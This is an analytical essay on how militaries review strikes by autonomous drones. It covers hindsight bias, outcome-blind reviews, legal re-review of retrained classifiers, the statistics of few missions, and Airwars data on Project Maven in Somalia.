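A critic could object that the standard is easiest on commanders who rush. If reviewers consider only what a commander could find out in the time he had, they will expect less of someone who decides in ninety seconds than of someone who takes an hour. Yet the commander may have set that pace himself, and he may also have chosen an autonomous weapon that acts faster than anyone can supervise. Reviewers would then excuse him for not knowing what his own choices left him no time to find out.

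The Cove recounts press reports that Israeli personnel approved targets from Lavender, a system used in Gaza, after considering each one for about twenty seconds. The Israeli military disputes the reports and describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. If twenty seconds was the normal time, reviewers who examined only those twenty seconds would probably find that most operators had behaved reasonably.

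Reviewers should judge the choice of tempo and machine as a separate decision, by the same standard. Before the launch, when he was under less pressure, the commander in the invented mission decided how the drone would be supervised, what it would do if it lost its link, and how much time to allow for planning. Reviewers can ask what he knew then and what he could reasonably have found out. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders record such choices in an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. People would work through the likely situations in simulations, slowed down where the machine acts too fast to follow. Investigators could examine the directive after an incident.

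This reply answers most of the objection, but only if reviewers ask what harm waiting could have done. If a drone could have counted the traffic in half an hour and the radar trucks usually stayed in place all day, the commander had no good reason to skip the count. But if friendly aircraft were due over the area in ten minutes, waiting half an hour might have led to a pilot's death. Sometimes an enemy or an apparent enemy limits the time to decide, as when the crew of the Vincennes had about seven minutes between the first radar contact and the missile impact.

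Someone other than the unit commander may also have set the tempo. If headquarters demanded twenty launches a day from a unit with enough staff to plan five, the unit commander may have done as well as anyone could. Investigators who looked only at the unit would then blame the wrong person or nobody. They should identify headquarters' demand as a separate decision and refer it to someone who can judge it.

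Hindsight also distorts how reviewers judge earlier decisions. After any accident, they can think of one more question that somebody should have asked the month before. They can limit this by stating which check they think the commander should have made, how long it would have taken, and what result would have changed his decision. For example, a reviewer might write, "He should have asked for a traffic count, which took other units 30 minutes, and should not have launched if it exceeded 40 vehicles." This is specific enough if someone can explain the figure of 40, whereas "He should have been more careful" includes none of these details.

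Too much blame also does harm. Levy cites research in which people took fewer risks when they knew others would judge them in hindsight. She thinks this could be a problem if it made commanders afraid of risky but justified decisions. Some of that caution would protect civilians. But because hardly anyone investigates a drone that returns without firing, a commander afraid of blame might also raise the minimum score to 0.99, let real radar trucks pass and leave aircrews to face the missiles.

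### Hiding the outcome from reviewers

Warning reviewers about hindsight bias is the easiest remedy and probably the least useful. Decades of research suggest that warnings have little effect, and most of the students Baron and Hershey questioned already knew that the outcome should not count. Asking reviewers to write down how the same mission could have ended differently may help a little more, because it makes them consider possibilities they tend to overlook once they know the real outcome.

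A better approach is to keep the outcome from some of the reviewers. For the invented mission, someone would assemble the order, the intelligence, the mission settings and the test results as they stood at launch, and send them to three officers in other units. Each officer would work alone and answer four questions:

- Would you have launched?
- What would you have checked first?
- How likely did you think it was that the drone would hit the wrong vehicle?
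- Would another competent commander reasonably have disagreed with you?

If two of the three officers would have launched with the same settings, it would be hard to call the commander's decision unreasonable, whatever the third thought. If all three asked for a traffic count, that would be strong evidence that a reasonable commander would have asked for one, and stronger than the same opinion from an investigator who had seen the wrecked water truck.

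Someone who prepares the file knowing the outcome might unintentionally mislead reviewers by including the report about water deliveries and leaving out eleven others, or by moving that report to the top. The safest file is the complete folder in its original order, even if it is tedious to read. Reviewers who only received files about bad strikes would guess that something had gone wrong, so the army could mix each of these with three files from missions that hit the intended target.

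Outcome-blind review needs qualified officers who have not heard about the outcome, and they would be hard to find after a strike as widely reported as the one on the school in Minab. The method also suits the decision to launch better than the supervisor's decisions, because a recording that stops just before impact gives reviewers a strong hint. They could instead watch several clips of equal length, each ending at a moment when the supervisor might have intervened. An army also cannot use this method to find out what happened or why the classifier made the mistake, because investigators need to know the outcome.

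The outcome also contains useful information, as the rise from 20 to 44 per cent shows, so the three officers should learn what the drone hit, but only after they have given their verdicts. An officer who then changes his verdict should explain which fact about the commander's decision the outcome revealed. A good reason would be "The battle damage assessment made us look again at the traffic, and it turned out that the staff knew about the bridge." It would not be enough to say "It killed a driver", because the officer already knew that a wrong hit might do that.

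The experiments support this remedy only indirectly. They show that people who don't know an outcome judge differently from people who do, but not that blind reviews would make military findings fairer or reduce later errors. Still, blind reviews take little time. If three officers spend two hours on each of four files, reviewing one disputed strike takes 24 hours of work, much less than a formal investigation.

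### Writing forecasts down before launch

The launch sheet already lists what the crew expect the drone to do. The commander can add a few lines about what he expects it to find. For the invented mission, they might read:

- about 20 vehicles in the box, two of them radar trucks (source: yesterday's satellite image)
- chance that the drone attacks the wrong vehicle: about one in six
- cancel if traffic exceeds 40 vehicles

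People misremembered their forecasts about Nixon's trips, so recording a commander's expectations beforehand would be more reliable than asking him about them a week later. It would also reveal some poor decisions before the launch. For example, a commander who cannot say how many vehicles to expect would realize that he should ask while there is still time.

If a commander wrote that the chance of a wrong hit was one in six, one wrong hit would not prove that forecast wrong. Reviewers can check the commander's reasons more easily than the number. They can count the vehicles in the satellite image or ask why the limit was 40.

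Written forecasts may tempt commanders to protect themselves. If they learn that investigators search the sheets for mistakes, some will write "wrong hit possible" on every one, which is always true but useless. Others will worry about seeing "one in six" in a newspaper beside a photograph of the dead driver. Leaving the line blank does not remove that risk, because investigators would then have to estimate the odds themselves after seeing the same photograph. Senior officers can help by asking for a number every time and by defending commanders who gave an honest one and were unlucky.

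The Cove suggests a question a legal officer could ask a commander who has very little time: what would you ask before authorising this if you had ten more seconds? The answer takes only a moment to record, and it shows reviewers which doubt mattered most before the outcome made another seem more important.

### Reviewing missions that went well

In the example of 1,000 launches, 96 of the 200 poor decisions destroyed a radar truck. A unit that reviews only its wrong hits will miss nearly half of its poor decisions, and the commanders who made them will probably believe their method works. Baron and Hershey remark that people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policy decisions that turn out well.

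The fictional commander in The Cove's article has ninety seconds to decide. He does not know whether his own country's standard or the ally's applies, and he makes up a procedure as the time runs out. The strike goes as planned. The article concludes that he was lucky to invent the right procedure and that the next commander might not be. An inquiry would not normally examine that strike, although it exposed a gap in training as clearly as a disaster would have.

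Some evidence suggests that people learn from reviewing successes. Business Psychology's *Latest Findings* summarises an experiment by the psychologist Shmuel Ellis with two navigation classes in the Israeli military. Reviews that covered successes as well as failures worked significantly better than the old procedure. However, navigation exercises differ greatly from air strikes, and the experiment measured how well people performed, not how fairly anyone judged them.

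Reviewing successful strikes takes more effort for each poor decision found than reviewing wrong hits. If reviewers could recognise every poor decision from its file, examining all 237 wrong hits would turn up 104, or 44 for every 100 files. Examining a random tenth of the successful strikes would add about 76 files and turn up about ten more poor decisions, or 13 for every 100. An army short of reviewers might reasonably choose a smaller sample, but if it reviews no successful strikes, it won't learn about the other 96 commanders who made poor decisions until their later decisions lead to wrong hits.

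The sample of successful missions has to be random, as with the crew's uneventful flights, or commanders will nominate the successes they are proud of. Reviewers should examine these missions before they learn who gets credit for them, because outcome bias also helps lucky commanders. The officers in Lipshitz's study thought better of decision makers who succeeded, and once a commander has a medal for destroying a radar truck, few colleagues will want to ask how many other vehicles were on the road.

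## Acting on the findings, and how much a few missions can show

Suppose the review of the water truck strike is over. The engineers have confirmed that the classifier mistakes filling pipes for folded antennas. The reviewers have found that nobody asked for a traffic count, and that "continue search" was a factory setting nobody in the unit had noticed. The enemy's radar trucks are still out there, and the commander has to decide how to use the drone tomorrow.

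### What the commander can change

Narrowing the mission settings is the quickest remedy, but it has a price. At a minimum score of 0.85, the classifier in the earlier example flagged 90 per cent of radar trucks and 2 per cent of other vehicles. Suppose that at 0.95 it flags 60 per cent and 0.5 per cent:

| | Minimum 0.85 | Minimum 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of radar trucks flagged | 90% | 60% |
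| Chance that a flagged vehicle is a radar truck, if one vehicle in 10 is | 83% | 93% |
| The same chance, if one vehicle in 50 is | 48% | 71% |

Even with a higher minimum score, the drone is less reliable in the busy box than it was in the quiet box with the old minimum, and it now ignores four radar trucks in ten. The commander would do better to pick a quieter place or hour. A higher minimum also protects poorly against this fault, because some water trucks with pipes may score above 0.95.

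The commander can add supervision by changing the lost-link setting to "return home". That would have prevented the strike, but an enemy who learns of the setting can use a jammer to send every drone home. A drone set to keep searching without firing would at least bring back pictures. Assigning one supervisor to each drone also helps, provided the supervisor has time to act before the weapon fires.

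Suspending the drone makes sense when nobody yet knows which missions the fault affects. The commander should ask what the unit will use instead, since artillery fired at the same road may be no safer for the people on it. He should also write down the conditions for lifting the suspension, or it may end simply because somebody needs the drone. American forces have no general rule requiring such a pause. Hudson (2026) complains in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that the Pentagon is shortening the path from data to strike without requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians.

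Retraining the crew will fix the missing traffic count but won't address the pipe. Because crews rotate, adding a line for the count to the launch sheet will probably fix the omission for longer than retraining would.

Only the developer can repair the classifier. A useful fault report includes the original images, the software version, the settings and the scores, along with examples of any water trucks that the drone labelled correctly. The developer may need months to act on the report, so the unit should immediately warn others who fly the same type of drone.

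### New tests and new legal reviews

If the developer retrains the classifier, the unit receives classifier 18, which may recognise filling pipes but may also have become worse at something else. The American directive on autonomy in weapons requires regression testing after software changes, which means repeating earlier tests to check that the safety features still work. Engineers can run stored images from past flights through the new version, but if the update also affects the route, those images cannot show where the new software would have flown.

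The law may require another check. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons anyway. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, explains the American practice. Reviewers ask whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or belongs to a prohibited category. If soldiers modify a weapon in the field and this substantially changes its intended use or expected effects, the original legal opinion no longer applies, and the Army's National Security Law Division has to review the weapon again.

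Army policy leaves "substantially" open to interpretation. For the invented drone, a cautious reading might look like this:

| Change | New tests | New legal review |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller box or higher minimum score | Check that the drone loads the setting | Unlikely |
| Lost link: return home | Short flight with the link switched off | Unlikely |
| Minimum score lowered to 0.60 | Yes, because more wrong vehicles will pass | Ask a lawyer |
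| Classifier retrained on water trucks | Yes, on every vehicle type | Depends on how its behaviour changed |
| Fuel trucks added as targets | Yes | Yes |

Retrained classifiers are hard to review quickly enough. Lawyers and engineers at a 2025 symposium discussed an enemy who puts tyres on tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. A software update could fix this within hours, but a central office in the United States cannot review updates that fast. McKee and Colclough suggest letting unit lawyers do a preliminary review, letting a theatre headquarters approve changes to a weapon that the central office has already reviewed, or creating a board that can fast-track urgent cases. They also want the Army to define when retraining a weapon on new enemy tactics requires a review.

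Delegation would be faster, but a brigade's lawyer advises the commander who wants the drone back in the air, and the lawyer probably has no way to test a classifier. The Army could reduce both problems by agreeing on a test in advance. If the new version did at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of pictures for each type of vehicle, including ambulances and buses, the old opinion would stand. If it did worse on any type, the case would go to the central office.

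### Weapons that keep learning

Unlike the invented drone, some future weapons may keep learning in the field, so the weapon a commander launches on Friday could differ from the one that passed its review on Monday.

A legal review before deployment would have to cover everything a weapon might later learn, which is probably impossible except for very tightly limited systems. Many specialists therefore favour repeated reviews after deployment. The International Committee of the Red Cross already considers that a weapon needs another review if somebody modifies it after the first, and it seems reasonable to treat changes the weapon makes to itself the same way.

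The counterargument that learning improves a weapon's methods without changing its purpose is convincing for aiming, since a drone that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving truck is still attacking trucks. It is much less convincing for identification, because a drone that adjusts what it accepts as a radar truck is changing what it attacks.

Periodic reviews can also come too late. If a drone picks up a dangerous habit on Tuesday and the review is on Friday, it can kill people for three days before anyone checks. And if forty drones learn separately, they come to behave differently, so a good record for one is weaker evidence about the others. An army can avoid most of these problems by letting drones collect data in flight but changing their software only on the ground, where engineers can test one new version and load it onto all of them.

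DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, worked roughly this way with the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly. The agency announced in April 2024 that its team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. In September 2023, the aircraft flew mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and, according to DARPA, did not have to take over from the software during the dogfights.

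The 21 flights show that a team can change software quickly when it has engineers on hand, a test range, and a pilot ready to take the controls. A unit at the front usually has none of these. The flights are also weaker evidence of reliability than 21 flights with unchanged software would be. On average, about 5,000 lines of code changed per flight, so a late flight tested a rather different program from an early one.

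### Reporting faults beyond the unit

The House of Representatives' defence policy bill for fiscal 2027 would give the armed forces a way to pool fault reports. According to the House Armed Services Committee, section 1501 would set up a permanent Pentagon programme to report, track, analyse and remedy incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the programme would cover development, testing and purchasing as well as use.

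The law firm Wiley, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), called the proposal the first of its kind and noted that the draft provided for protected disclosures but was vague on other details. Operators need such protection as much as witnesses in safety investigations do, but the definition of an incident matters at least as much. If it covers only harm, the programme will receive a report about an attack that killed a driver but not about an identical attack that a supervisor called off the week before.

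The programme is not yet law, because the two chambers still have to agree on the defence bill. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain and politically complicated, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers. The text was apparently still not final in early December, when Defense Daily called the bill's support for a new autonomous warfare command tenuous.

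### What thirty good missions show

Suppose the unit flies again with the new settings and the next 30 missions go well. If the drone fails in a proportion *p* of its missions, and one failure does not make another more likely, the chance of 30 clean missions in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. That chance is 5 per cent when the failure rate is 9.5 per cent, so 30 clean missions rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above 9.5 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, but these missions alone are not enough to establish that.

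If there have been no failures, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of missions. Lowering it to 1 per cent takes about 300 missions without a failure, or about 470 with one.

A small number of strikes is more useful for detecting a serious fault. Suppose the commander accepts a wrong-hit rate of 4 per cent and decides to ground the drone if it hits two wrong vehicles within 20 strikes. If the drone's true rate is 4 per cent, this rule would ground it by chance 19 per cent of the time. If an update had raised the rate to 16 per cent, the rule would ground it 85 per cent of the time. That makes the rule a tolerable alarm, and the unit can set it up before the first launch.

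It is much harder to show that a moderate improvement is real. Suppose a correction cuts wrong hits from 4 per cent of strikes to 2 per cent. The number of strikes needed before the change, and again after it, is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. The answer is about 1,140 strikes on each side. A unit that makes ten strikes a week would need more than two years of records before the change and another two years after it.

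If the correction halved the rate of wrong hits, the unit would expect four in the 100 strikes before it and two in the 100 after. The second hundred would still contain at least as many wrong hits as the first in about one case in four. If the correction had done nothing, the second hundred would contain fewer wrong hits than the first about 43 per cent of the time.

Units also tend to change something just after a bad run, which makes the change look more effective than it is. A drone with a steady 4 per cent rate of hitting the wrong vehicle will sometimes, by chance, hit eight wrong vehicles in 100 strikes. If the commander then orders new training, the next 100 strikes will produce four wrong hits on average even if the training has no effect, and the unit may credit the training for the drop.

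### Why the count keeps starting again

All these calculations assume that the missions are comparable. If the unit flies 30 missions a month, it will reach 300 in ten months, but a developer who updates the classifier every month will have replaced it nine times by then. The unit would have ten series of 30 missions, each of which can rule out only failure rates above 9.5 per cent. Combining the series is reasonable if an update changed only the map display, but risky if it changed how the drone recognises trucks.

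A drone's error rate can also rise without any change to its software, because the enemy adapts. Once crews have learned that the drone ignores a tank covered in tyres, its excellent record against bare tanks is weak evidence of how it will perform on the next mission. An enemy who finds out about the filling pipe might paint out the antennas on his radar trucks, or fit pipes to worthless vehicles to draw fire.

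Counting vehicles instead of missions gives larger numbers. If the drone passes 20 vehicles on each flight, 30 flights give 600 sightings, and engineers can run each new classifier on all the stored pictures. But the same water truck may appear on 25 of those flights, and 25 pictures of one truck are much weaker evidence than pictures of 25 trucks. The stored pictures were also taken before the enemy started using its latest trick.

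The commander will usually have to decide without statistical proof. An explanation that engineers have tested, such as the filling pipe, can justify a change after a single strike, and it would be unacceptable to allow 1,140 more strikes in order to be certain.

### Errors and successes that go uncounted

Reviewers who start from strikes can estimate how often the drone hits the wrong vehicle, but not how often it flies past the right one. For that, the unit needs a second source, such as intercepted signals. If the signals showed a radar transmitting from the search box during 12 flights and the drone found it on seven, the unit would know that the drone missed it on the other five, which strike reports would not show. This comparison still leaves out any radar that was not transmitting.

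Mission records can just as easily omit attacks that the drone or its supervisor rightly withheld. One wrong strike in 20 encounters with harmless vehicles suggests an error rate of 5 per cent, while one in 2,000 suggests 0.05 per cent. Without a count of the vehicles the drone left alone, reviewers cannot tell which rate is closer to the truth, and may tighten settings that were working well.

Some failures are never reported, and the armed forces do not accept others. Airwars, a British organisation that counts civilian casualties from local and public reports, says that warring parties rarely track the effects of their own actions and do it poorly when they try. It put the minimum likely number of civilian deaths in the battle for Deir Ezzor, in Syria, at 695, while the United States admitted to fewer than 30. American forces twice rejected one of the alleged incidents, a strike on 18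 March 2019, as not credible. Airwars notes that they reopened the case only after widespread press attention.

Airwars may be wrong about some of these deaths, since it has no access to American video. But a military finding of insufficient evidence can easily be recorded as zero deaths. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes* relays an Al Jazeera report on two days of American strikes in southern Somalia in November 2025. Residents reported 10 to 12 civilian deaths. The American command for Africa confirmed the strikes but found insufficient evidence to link them to the deaths, and didn't say whether it had interviewed any witnesses. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency recorded 12 deaths in the area, but these occurred over the following three days, when there was also ground fighting, so outsiders can't tell who caused each death.

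Missed failures also weaken the statistics. If reviewers notice only half of the drone's failures, 30 missions in which they notice none rule out only failure rates above about 19 per cent.

### Somalia before and after Project Maven

In November 2026, Airwars tried to measure what military AI had done to civilians over several years of strikes. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, looked at Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began using software to detect people and vehicles in drone footage. According to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, Maven reached an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars compared the alleged American strikes it had recorded there in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures:

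| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, but deaths per strike rose by only about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52, because there were also many more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths.

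The rise from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 may also be due to chance. The first rate is about 9 harmful strikes out of 64, and the second is a little over 30 out of 153. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap of that size roughly one time in four.

Other things changed besides Maven. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. The White House would neither confirm nor deny this. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. The reported rule change came nine months before Maven arrived, so Airwars' "before" period includes 15 months under the old rules and nine under the new ones. Separate figures for those nine months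 would help show whether the harm began to rise before Maven arrived.

Some of the difference could also come from a change in who collected the data. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, and the second period runs to the end of 2019.

In the version of *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that The Intercept published, Shabibi (2026) says there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading of the data, but there is equally little evidence that Maven caused the increase in civilian deaths. The article calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in a large enough sample of strikes, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which ones used it. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting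 civilians, but the published reply contains no figures.

Maven could have contributed to the deaths without making any strike less accurate. Its purpose was to find more targets faster, and the number of strikes more than doubled. A commander who tracked only the error rate per strike would miss harm caused by more frequent strikes.

Shabibi also describes a case in which the software's role is clearer. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm workers on their way home. The American military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Manson's book, so outsiders who examined the case earlier had no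 reason to ask what the software had detected. Even if Maven was right that a vehicle was there, reviewers would still need to know who decided that the people in it were hostile, and on what evidence.

The Pentagon could learn much more than Airwars can by marking each strike in which Maven first flagged the target and comparing those strikes with others made in the same months under the same rules. It would still have to check whether commanders used the software mainly for harder cases, such as moving vehicles at night, where people would also have made more mistakes.
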